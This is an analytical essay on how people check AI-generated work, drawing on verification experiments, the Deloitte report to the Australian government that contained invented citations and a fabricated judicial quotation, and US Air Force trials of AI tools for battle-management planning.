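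Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the material people could use to check AI answers. An AI system had extracted five answers from each of three articles on wildlife conservation, and the researchers replaced about 30 per cent of the answers with plausible false ones. The 162 participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. A third of them had the full article, a third had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation by another AI model.

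| Material for checking | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The last column follows from the two before it. If 30 per cent of the answers are wrong and people accept a share *w* of those, the acceptance rate minus the accuracy rate equals 0.3 × (2*w* − 1). For the group with AI explanations, the difference is 5.7 points, so *w* is about 60 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups because people with explanations also accepted nearly all the right answers. All three groups rated their confidence at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5, although the group with explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

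The participants had some excuse, because the instructions told them that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct and explain its conclusion. In fact, the researchers had asked that model to justify the answer, and it only sometimes flagged a false one. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people rely on a checker biased toward approval, which is a realistic danger if staff have one model review another's draft.

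Irons and colleagues also compared short answers, such as the location of a study, with synthesised answers, such as the study's main finding. For short answers, the type of material made no significant difference to accuracy. For synthesised answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. This comparison was exploratory, but the result fits the idea that people rely on an explanation when checking it requires combining several parts of a text.

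### Sources for claims that no source settles

In these three experiments, the material was enough to show whether an answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues asked questions with known answers, and even a synthesised answer about predators and grouse could be checked against the article. A reviewer checking a forecast that the main attack will come along the northern road can confirm the enemy's positions in the source, but she can't tell from it that the forecast is wrong.

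The source may still reassure her. Kim and colleagues found that people shown sources were more confident in their answers, rated the justification more highly and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Trust typically fell once people looked up the references and found them inaccurate. A forecast's references may be accurate, in which case looking them up would not reduce misplaced trust in the forecast.

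That is an inference from experiments on factual questions. A source could also help with a forecast by containing evidence that the draft left out. But for people who can't verify an answer, Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against the answer are a better model than a list of links, because they give the reader an objection to consider, which an accurate citation doesn't.

### Sixteen researchers check their own work

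Experimenters usually tell participants that some answers are wrong, or at least ask them to judge the answers. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched sixteen doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for half an hour. The participants chose tasks they already had to do for work, and said what they were thinking as they worked. They knew that the study was about seeking information, but not that it was about verification.

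When they were looking for literature, the researchers concentrated on checking whether the suggested sources were relevant and credible, because they generally distrusted AI answers. They were often less strict with other tasks:

- When they asked for summaries of papers they knew, they checked selectively. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers unchecked.
- Six put off verification until they needed the information for a thesis, article or other product.
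- Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them. One saw that the model had written GPT-4 where the paper said GPT-4v, and decided that it didn't matter.

Most of their checks concerned sources. They searched Google Scholar to see whether a paper existed, looked up the author's standing, or opened the paper to find the claim. In the invented staff estimate, these checks would show whether a publication exists and whether it contains the fuel rate. Some people also considered whether the paper was relevant to the point, which took longer. Several tools listed papers that had promising titles but did not support what the answer implied, and the researchers discovered this only by opening them.

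The checks often failed. One participant asked for sources three times and got invented references and the same two links repeatedly. Two followed links to missing or unrelated pages. Searching a paper for the model's wording didn't work when the model had paraphrased. Another participant rejected a relevant-looking paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review, a mistake the participant would have avoided by not checking. A participant who distrusted ChatGPT's arithmetic had more success recalculating an example in a programming environment.

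Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe these choices as weighing the drawbacks of checking against its benefits. Participants saw little point in checking answers that matched what they already knew. People who knew a subject well noticed small discrepancies and investigated them, while newcomers often didn't verify at all. As with the biographies, people checked least where they were least able to spot an error. A study of sixteen people can't show how common this pattern is, and participants didn't mention most of their quick decisions not to check.

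### Whether a passed check spreads confidence

There is therefore reasonable support for the claim that people check less when checking takes more effort, although much of it comes from which answers they accepted, not from counts of their checks. There is much less evidence that people trust unchecked claims more after finding other claims correct. None of these experiments had people check easy claims, find them correct and then say how much they trusted a judgment that no source could settle.

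The closest observation comes from one of the sixteen researchers, who had received inaccurate quotations from ChatGPT before and decided to check one in a summary. The quotation joined parts of two sentences from the same paragraph, but the participant accepted it as correct and didn't check the next two. Visani Scozzi and colleagues say that a successful check can induce a "state of trust". This was one person, and the trust carried over between quotations, where a successful check of one is at least relevant evidence about the others. The participant also hadn't checked the first quotation in the summary, so they may have skipped the later ones for another reason.

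Older experiments on AI predictions address more closely whether people trust an AI on hard questions because it got easy ones right. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Lu and Yin on how people's reliance on a model depends on its performance in decisions they feel sure about. They also report that Papenmeier and colleagues found people think an AI is less accurate when it makes mistakes on easy decisions than on difficult ones. A model that is always right about the obvious cases would therefore seem more accurate than it is overall. But the easy and difficult decisions in these experiments belonged to the same task, whereas copying a fuel rate and predicting an attack are different tasks.

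The halo effect is the broader tendency to let one good quality raise one's opinion of other qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a man highly for one quality, such as physique, tended to rate him highly for intelligence and leadership too. The effect makes it plausible that correct distances would improve a reader's opinion of a forecast. However, Thorndike's officers were rating men they knew, not deciding whether to believe one claim after checking another.

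Irons and colleagues found that trust spread between two AI systems. People who saw AI explanations rated their trust in the system that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who had the article. They trusted the explanations no more than others trusted the article. The researchers suggest a cycle in which people accept more answers, infer that the system is accurate, and then examine its answers less critically. This would be very close to the trap of verifying easy claims and trusting hard ones. But the researchers asked about trust only once, at the end, so we can't tell from the data whether acceptance raised trust or trust raised acceptance.

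In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, one of the 192 respondents rated their trust in AI answers at 90 to 95 per cent because the answers were usually very good. About a tenth said they adjusted their trust to the importance of the task, and 49 per cent said that encountering invented content had not changed their trust. These are self-reports, and people might not notice when their confidence in one claim spreads to another.

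Some results suggest that trust doesn't spread easily from one kind of claim to another. Among the sixteen researchers, those who had come across false references before were wary of references in particular, and some of the Boston students already trusted AI's mathematics specifically. If people judge a model's quotations, references and calculations separately, finding its distances correct might do little to raise their opinion of its forecasts. In the experiments with the misleading article, people's general trust in AI fell, but the article influenced them as much as before. A rise in general trust might likewise leave their view of a particular forecast unchanged.

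There is better evidence about checks that expose a falsehood. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it gave false information. Their paper, *Chat but Verify*, found that people who used a verification option then considered the information less credible. This doesn't show how confirming one claim affects trust in the claims around it.

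The data that Irons and colleagues collected could give an early indication of whether people who have just confirmed a location are more likely to accept a false main finding. Their participants judged short and synthesised answers from the same system in any order they liked. However, those who chose to start with the short answers might have differed from the others in other ways.

To test directly whether checking easy claims raises trust in hard ones, researchers could give two groups the same draft containing forecasts. One group would check twenty easy claims, all correct, while the other spent the same time on an unrelated task. Both would then estimate the chance that each forecast was right. Finding no errors could justify some extra confidence in the forecasts. To rule that out, the researchers could use a model whose facts are equally reliable whether its forecasts are good or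 bad, and tell the participants so. Any extra confidence among those who checked the claims would then be a mistake.

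## The Deloitte report to the Australian government

A reviewer also has to decide how far to trust a report's judgments when its easily checked claims turn out to be wrong. The Australian government faced this decision in 2025 over a report from the consultancy Deloitte, which cited nonexistent books and quoted words that a judge never wrote. Deloitte corrected the errors, repaid A$97,587.11 and said the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected.

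### A review of automated welfare penalties

Australians who receive unemployment payments usually have to look for work and attend appointments. If they miss an obligation, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework can suspend their payments and give them demerit points. After repeated failures, their payments can be reduced or cancelled. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to examine whether the system was working as law and policy required. Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a 237-page final report in July.

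The revised version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) describes thousands of lines of duplicative and conflicting code, the result of years of improvised fixes. It found that the system penalised people without an official's decision, which the law requires. The department had reported three "IT defects" affecting at least 1,326 people, but Deloitte concluded that two of them weren't software faults. The code worked as its designers had intended, but they had translated the policy badly. Deloitte said it could give no assurance about the system's decisions.

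These claims are hard for almost any outside reader to check. An engineer with the code, the legislation and enough time could test many of them, but a journalist or a law professor has no access to the code. Deloitte's evidence for the improvised fixes includes interviews, labelled MR18 and MR22, that the public can't read. A footnote that cites a published book is much easier to check, because a library catalogue will usually show whether the book exists.

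### What Deloitte told its client

Department staff had looked at the references before publication. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems on 1 July, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The citation of one invented book had no link, so clicking through the footnotes would not have exposed it.

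On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. Two books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford did not exist, and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams apparently did not exist either. The report cited a real article by Terry Carney but gave the wrong title. The department asked Deloitte for an answer the same day. Deloitte replied at 8.35 that evening that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and "in no way impact or affect the substantive content".

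Five days later the journalist sent a second list, which showed that this assurance was wrong. The report's text summarized *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case about robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. Deloitte quoted "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. The judge's name was Davies, the orders had no such paragraphs, and the quotation appeared nowhere in them. Deloitte also gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration case in three places.

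The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) set out its complaints in a letter dated 8 September. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, wrote that the errors risked "undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations". Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that AI tools probably contributed to the errors but, according to Rishniw, had never told her department. She asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of the fee, about 22 per cent of the total.

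Deloitte sent revised documents on 26 September, after what it called an independent review directed by its own Chief Risk Officer. Its covering letter lists the changes.

| Part of the report | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Footnotes and reference list | Invented works and wrong details | Deloitte corrected the citations |
| Summary of the Amato case | Invented quotation and wrong references | Deloitte revised the summary |
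| Wording | Grammar and structure | Deloitte edited for clarity |
| Account of AI use | No mention of AI | Deloitte disclosed the AI tool used on the computer code |
| Findings and recommendations | None, according to Deloitte | None |

### Errors that the checks missed

While Deloitte was reviewing the report, the department's staff did their own check. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought*, reported that the staff identified 59 potential errors in a "quick review". Their table has about 185 entries across the two documents, so they queried roughly a third. Some queries were minor. For example, one newspaper article had a date twelve days too early, and one paper was listed because the checker couldn't open it.

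The staff's notes cover titles, authors, dates, links, section numbers and whether a source could be found, but not whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. An entry marked "Accurate" had therefore passed, at most, the easiest of the five checks. The staff also marked Deloitte's interview records "Accurate", noting that they were on file and not publicly available.

Even the quick checks were unreliable. Deloitte had cited an Ombudsman's report five times as No 3 of 2017, when it was No 2. The staff flagged the wrong number three times and passed it twice. Five cases are too few to estimate the detection probability reliably, but they show that it can be well below 100 per cent even when an error takes a minute to confirm.

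Deloitte's own review missed errors too. The revised Statement of Assurance reports that 194,670 people lost payments to suspensions over three months, "or on average, 48,667 per month". The correct average is 64,890. Deloitte's figure is the total divided by four instead of three, and Deloitte made the same mistake with the demerit points. Simple division would have revealed the mistake. It doesn't affect the conclusions about the code, but it remained after a review that Deloitte described as comprehensive.

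Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* in October that the reissued report contained new citation errors, and that two academics whose work it cited questioned whether that work was relevant. They were concerned that Deloitte had replaced invented works with real ones that had little or nothing to do with welfare compliance. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published another corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

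Deloitte's first list of corrections, from the evening of 22 August, gives some support to that concern. Deloitte proposed replacing six citations of one of the invented books with a single book chapter co-written by Crawford. The original citations gave page numbers, such as 47–9 and 122–5, but the replacements gave none. A reader could now confirm that the chapter existed, but would have to read all of it to find out whether it supported any of the six passages.

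### An article that exists but may not support the point

The Carney citation had a different problem, which takes a minute to correct. Deloitte gave the right author, journal, year and issue, but called the article "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State". Its real title is "Automation and conditionality: towards 'virtual' social security?"

The journalist raised a second objection in the query. Deloitte had cited Carney to support a recommendation to develop an overall strategy for the computer system, including "core architectural principles to ensure modularity". A modular system has separate parts that engineers can change without rewriting the rest. But according to the query, Carney's article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality". Conditionality means attaching conditions to welfare payments.

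Deloitte called the supposed conflict "largely academic in nature" and misguided. It read Carney as objecting that excessive conditionality makes a system inflexible and treats everyone alike. Deloitte wanted modular software because it would allow for human assessment and complex cases.

Deloitte's reply is reasonable, though limited. Conditionality is about what the state demands of people, and modularity is about how engineers organise code, so someone could oppose strict conditions and still favour modular software. The journalist's objection therefore doesn't show that Carney contradicts the recommendation.

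However, a source needs to support the point it is cited for, not just avoid contradicting it. In its explanation, Deloitte uses Carney as a source for the problem of inflexible systems and supplies the modular solution itself. It quoted no passage in which Carney recommends modular software. On Deloitte's own account, the citation appears not to support the point, and correcting the article's title doesn't fix that.

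The recommendation could still be good, because engineers have reasons for preferring modular code that don't depend on an article about social security. A failure of this kind shows that the stated support is missing, so the reviewer still has to find out whether there is other support.

### AI for the citations and AI for the code

In its letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released, Deloitte described two uses of AI. The first was in the technical analysis, where Deloitte had the department's consent to use tools built on an OpenAI model to help analyse the system's code. The department held the licence and hosted the tools on its own cloud service.

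The second use of AI came when the team was preparing the documents for publication. Deloitte staff gave ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house system, a list of sources and draft citations, and used them to complete the citations in the required style. They also used the tools to shorten an existing summary of the Amato case. Deloitte attributed the citation errors to this work.

If that account is right, the invented references were added to the report after the analysis was complete. They would then have a different cause from any errors in the analysis, so they would be weak evidence about whether the analysis is sound, much as a printer's error in a bibliography is weak evidence about a book's argument.

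Some of the corrections fit Deloitte's account better than others. A tool that garbled a real citation could easily have produced the wrong title for Carney's article, because the other details match. The chapter that Deloitte substituted for one of the invented books attributed to Crawford has the same publisher and year as the book. But the work attributed to Adams was supposedly a 2012 law journal article about choice, responsibility and the regulation of behaviour. Deloitte proposed to replace it with a 2014 article from another journal about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office, and a second work by different authors. It is hard to see how formatting alone could have turned the 2014 citation into the 2012 one.

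Weak review at Deloitte may also have let through errors from both uses of AI. Deloitte told Finance that its staff had reviewed the output of both the code tools and MyAssist, and had corrected some errors but not all. It did not say which tools had produced the errors that the staff missed. Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter from its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, who accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The false citations are a much stronger reason to worry about the code analysis if the same people reviewed it with the same care than if engineers reviewed it separately and thoroughly.

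The released correspondence doesn't record anyone outside Deloitte repeating the code analysis. The Department of Finance opened an inquiry, which was still under way in December. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), Finance asked Deloitte how independent its investigators had been from the project team, and how it knew that similar problems did not "remain undetected elsewhere". Those questions are about Deloitte's conduct and controls, so answering them wouldn't show whether its description of the code was right.

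### Whether the recommendations can be trusted

Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney academic who found the first errors, thought the whole report had lost its authority. In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025), he said that nobody could trust the report's recommendations because its method was "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert". The department's spokesman told Tadros and Karp that the substance of the review stood and the recommendations hadn't changed.

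Rudge was responding to the revised report, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI on the code. He took this as confirmation that AI had invented the references and that "the core analysis was done by an AI". His conclusion went further than the disclosure supports, because Deloitte's letter to Finance attributes the false references to different work, and the review also drew on interviews, policy documents and legislation. Deloitte was partly responsible for the misunderstanding, since its list of changes mentions disclosing the AI used on the code but not the AI it blamed for the errors.

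He made a stronger argument to the Associated Press (2025). He said that Deloitte had cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it. He considered misquoting a judge more serious, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. A reader who can't inspect the code has to rely on Deloitte's care and legal understanding, and the Amato summary is evidence against both.

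Deloitte's position also has some support, because its main findings about the code rest on interviews, departmental records and the legislation. Removing an invented law book doesn't remove that evidence. If Deloitte could delete or replace so many academic references without changing any recommendations, the recommendations probably never depended much on them. That makes Deloitte's defence more plausible, but it also means the original footnotes were more misleading about what the recommendations were based on.

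A footnote in the June Statement of Assurance cited two works as examples of the academic literature that the team had reviewed, and one of them was an invented book attributed to Crawford. The September version of the footnote cites nine works, and only one of them, an article by Carney, was in the June version. The published text doesn't show whether Deloitte had read the other eight before June or looked for them afterwards.

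The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* independently supports one of the hard findings. It examined whether the agencies had cancelled people's payments lawfully. According to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under target compliance framework*, the Ombudsman found that cancellations under one section of the social security law were not lawful. In a briefing, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations noted that the Ombudsman's findings and Deloitte's recommendations shared themes, including poor alignment with the law and the handling of discretion.

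The Ombudsman's agreement with Deloitte makes it more likely that Deloitte was right about the mismatch between the system and the law. It is weaker support than two entirely separate discoveries would be, because the department suspected a problem and had paused some cancellations in July 2024, before either investigation began. The Ombudsman didn't repeat Deloitte's code analysis, so the agreement is little evidence of how badly the code had deteriorated or whether Deloitte's proposed remedies would work.

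Several kinds of evidence could settle more of the dispute:

- **Earlier drafts.** If the drafts from before the AI formatting cite real sources, Deloitte's explanation is right. If the invented works were already there, the problem began during the research. This would be the cheapest test, provided that Deloitte kept the drafts.
- **Records of the code analysis.** The prompts, the AI output and the staff's corrections would show how often the tool was wrong and how carefully people checked it.
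- **A fresh check of the code.** Engineers with no connection to Deloitte could draw findings at random and trace each one from the legislation to the code. Twenty confirmed findings would still be compatible with an error rate of 14 per cent.

None of these would fully settle whether the recommendations are wise. Engineers can confirm that the code is convoluted and still disagree about whether to repair or replace it. To judge the recommendations, someone would have to identify the evidence each one needs and compare each one with the alternatives.

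### Errors that outsiders can prove

Rudge told the Associated Press he knew at once that something was wrong, because he had never heard of the book and its title was outside Crawford's field. Checking it took him almost no effort. Crawford could then confirm that she hadn't written it, and no expert had to interpret the evidence. An outsider who suspected a mistake in the code analysis would have needed access to a government computer system, and Deloitte could have disputed the result.

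In its letter of 22 August, Deloitte rejected the criticism of how it had used Carney's argument, and that point remained in dispute. But it admitted the errors in the references and supplied replacements within hours. The invented books led to an apology and a refund.

The same selection probably affects other cases. By December 2025 Deloitte faced a similar controversy over AI errors in a report for a Canadian provincial government, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that officials were also asking about the use of AI to cheat in exams at KPMG, another Big Four firm, though such cheating doesn't show whether any of KPMG's reports to clients were wrong.

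A list of public scandals could mislead readers about which errors are most common. Suppose that among 100 AI-assisted reports, 10 contain an invented source and 30 contain a serious inference error. If outsiders expose half of the first group and 2 per cent of the second, the public will hear of five reports with invented sources and, on average, fewer than one with a serious inference error. Invented sources would seem about eight times as common as serious inference errors, although they were a third as common.

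Nobody knows the real percentages, and the lack of public cases is no evidence that bad inferences are frequent. Waiting for someone to notice an unfamiliar title, as a law professor did with this report, will mostly uncover more suspect references. A government could estimate the percentages by choosing consultancy reports at random and paying independent experts, with access to the underlying data, to check the reasoning as well as the references.

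## The US Air Force tests of AI-generated attack plans

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI tools that generate attack plans. Its evaluators judged whether whole plans would work, which is harder to check than whether a distance or a footnote is correct. In the second of three trials, the tools worked far faster than people but made subtle mistakes in matching weapons to conditions. In the third, the best tool's plans were workable twice as often as people's plans.

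### Three steps of an attack plan

The Air Force calls the trials DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Its battle laboratory, the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, ran them in Las Vegas. In each two-week trial, software teams built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets during an operation. The battle managers then worked through simulated combat.

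The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each of the 2025 trials covered one decision.

| Trial | Decision | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Which actions to consider, such as attack, rescue or resupply | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Errors on par with human ones |
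| DASH-2, July | Which weapon to use on a target | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Errors on par with human ones, but not all plans viable |
| DASH-3, September | How to support, route and time the operation | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of human ones |

Four companies and a team of the laboratory's own coders took part in DASH-1, and six companies and a military team took part in each of the others. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) explains that battle managers in DASH-1 went through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Practice may account for some of their improvement, because the run with the software came second.

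It is mostly unclear which tools were language models. Raft, a company in DASH-1, said its platform combined AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) with "both limited and large language models", according to Intelligence Community News' *Raft demos StarSage*. The Air Force didn't identify the companies or their methods in its accounts of DASH-2 and DASH-3. Software that searches through combinations of aircraft and weapons may make different mistakes from a model that writes prose, so the trials are only indirect evidence about AI-drafted staff estimates.

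### Ten plans in eight seconds

Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that led the trials, described DASH-2 to reporters in September 2025. The AI tools had generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to generate three. But he said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). He attributed this partly to the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

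The general did not say how many plans failed, but The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of the errors. A tool might match a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for cloudy weather.

The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because people also make plans that fail. Neither account gives the human error rate in DASH-2, so similar accuracy could mean that the software and the people both did well or both did poorly.

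### Why a sensor mismatch survives easy checks

Suppose a plan sends a fighter to attack an armoured column with an infrared-guided missile. A reviewer confirms that the fighter is available and can carry the missile, that the missile is in stock and can destroy armoured vehicles, and that the column is where the plan puts it. Each detail is correct, including the forecast of thick cloud in a separate weather report, but the missile's sensor can't pick out the vehicles through the cloud.

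The number of possible mismatches in a plan grows faster than the number of details. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager in DASH-2, described a complicated task to DefenseScoop in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The task needed a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. With the target and the weather, that makes eight elements. A reviewer can check each element separately in eight checks, but the elements form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and some failures involve three elements at once.

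Most of those pairs don't matter, and an experienced battle manager knows which ones do. Verification is therefore hard largely because it takes expertise to ask the right question. Once someone asks whether this sensor works in this weather, they may be able to find the answer in a minute with a weapons manual and a forecast. But the plan doesn't include the claim that the sensor will work in cloud, so a reviewer who checks it claim by claim has nothing to mark as wrong.

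This makes the sensor error different from a bad forecast of what an enemy will do. A staff can list known combinations in advance, such as sensor against weather or distance against fuel, and turn them into easy claims by requiring an answer for each. It can't do this for a combination nobody has thought of, or for an enemy's decision.

### One change that would have removed most of a tool's errors

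Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that a single change to the algorithm in one company's tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. The change would have corrected more than 20 of the roughly 30 invalid recommendations in every 100, which suggests that the algorithm had left out or mishandled one factor. Ohlund didn't identify the change, so it may have had nothing to do with weather. He said that it "would have" raised validity, which leaves open whether anyone ran the corrected tool.

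Errors that share a cause occur in clusters, as they can in text from a language model. A reviewer who finds one can search for every other plan with the same fault, but a sample without errors can mislead her. If a tool ignores cloud cover and she checks twenty of its plans for a clear day, all twenty may pass, and she learns nothing about how it plans for an overcast day.

### Five hundred hours of review

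Two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or around 300 per problem. If each solution took five minutes to review, one person would need 500 hours to review one company's solutions and 1,000 hours to review both companies'. At one minute each, reviewing both would take 200 hours.

The human staff also took about five minutes per plan, creating three in 16 minutes. If a proper review takes that long, reviewing three AI plans saves almost no time over writing three. The AI may still offer a better plan than the staff would have thought of. Several battle managers told DefenseScoop that the exercise had made them consider space, naval and cyber options outside their usual work.

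The tools ranked the 6,000 solutions by the commander's intent and the situation, so nobody would read them all. A reviewer could check the top three for each of the 20 problems in five hours, at five minutes each, but would then depend on the ranking. If the software doesn't account for cloud both when it creates plans and when it ranks them, all three could have the same fault, and a plan that would have worked could be ranked lower.

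### Ninety-seven per cent against 48

In DASH-3, personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on broader problems. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, these included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

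Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human ones. Ohlund said that his team had observed no hallucinations.

There is a plausible explanation for this large difference. The people and the tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on the performance of missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the people often forgot or misremembered it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund told Breaking Defense. Someone who loses track of one constraint among dozens will produce a plan whose parts don't fit together. DASH-3 is therefore evidence against assuming that AI gets the details right and people are better at combining them.

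Ohlund gave several reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual data. The company behind the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, and the 97 per cent is partly the result of that human preparation.

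The comparison also has a selection effect, because the 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent is for human plans in general. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores or the best human crew's score. Because the trial included several tools, the top-scoring tool would probably score lower in a repeat.

Henley also does not give the number of plans. One failure in 33 and three in 100 both give a success rate of 97 per cent, but if failures are independent, the first is compatible at the 95 per cent level with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent and the second with up to 8 per cent. Both limits are far below the human failure rate of 52 per cent, so a small sample alone would not explain the gap.

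### What counted as viable

The published accounts don't define viability. Before the trial, the Air Force told companies it would ask how many decisions the human-machine team missed, how fast and error-free its decisions were, and how confident the operator was in its solution. The request for proposals, which BidNet Direct reproduces, adds that the Air Force would assess software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience, but it sets no standard for a viable plan.

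In the narrowest sense, a viable plan is one that the aircraft can carry out with the fuel and time available, and a computer can calculate whether they can. Ohlund said that the tools accounted for fuel, timing, routes, risk and the mix of forces when generating plans, but this does not describe how anyone marked the plans. "Tactically valid" suggests that experts also judged whether the plans made military sense. Neither term implies that a plan would have succeeded against an enemy who reacted to it.

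Henley doesn't name the members of the "assessment team" she mentions in DASH-1. For DASH-3, she doesn't identify the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from software. Judges who knew could have been stricter or more lenient with the AI.

The treatment of weather matters because of the sensor error in DASH-2. The simulation was limited, so people added weather to DASH-3 by hand, as events such as a closed airfield or a delay. Ohlund said that weather wasn't a primary focus. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then the laboratory's commander, described it as something crews had to discuss and work around, and SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* calls it a key focus. Both descriptions could be right if the crews had to deal with weather but the tools had no detailed weather data. In that case, a plan with an infrared weapon under thick cloud could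 have counted as viable, and the 97 per cent doesn't show that developers had fixed the DASH-2 error.

The report of no hallucinations is also less informative than it sounds. Henley describes hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, but about 3 per cent of even the best tool's plans weren't viable, so the observers must have been looking for something narrower, probably invented facts. A tool can avoid inventing facts and still combine real weapons and real targets badly. And if some of the tools weren't language models, it would be unsurprising that they didn't invent facts.

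### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial that linked all three decisions, using tools from different companies. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, writes that airmen and members of the Space Force acted as "expert evaluators" who stress-tested the AI's decision logic. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and completed five or six in that time with the software. That is about ten or twelve minutes per task, including any checking. Henley doesn't report how the team divided those minutes or what share of the plans was viable. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions.

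Linking the steps gives errors more chances to enter a plan. DASH-3 tested only one of the 13 battle management decisions, and Ohlund said that none of its tools was ready for operational use. If each of the 13 decisions had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 0.97^13, or about 67 per cent. People could catch some errors between steps, and errors with a common cause would change the figure.

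Another DASH trial followed in July 2026, according to a photograph caption in Henley's U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley reports that software showed companies and operators measurements of how each run had gone, but she gives no viability figures. Ohlund said that the trials were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Plans for such problems will be harder to score, because competent experts may disagree about which ones are good.

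Other military work with language models is further from a test of this kind. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes Thunderforge, a US system meant to automatically draft operations plans and orders and wargame courses of action, but gives no trial results for it. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated three language models' answers to five tactical questions. Average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5, and the main weakness was the relevance of the passages the system retrieved. The questions came from a published manual, so a reader could check the answers against it, which nobody can do with a plan for a new situation. The Fort Polk account of army staff work has no count of reviewers' checks either.

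### Operators' trust in the tools

Henley said trust in the tools grew during DASH-3. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust in the system. In DASH-2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that these reasons made battle managers more confident in their decisions.

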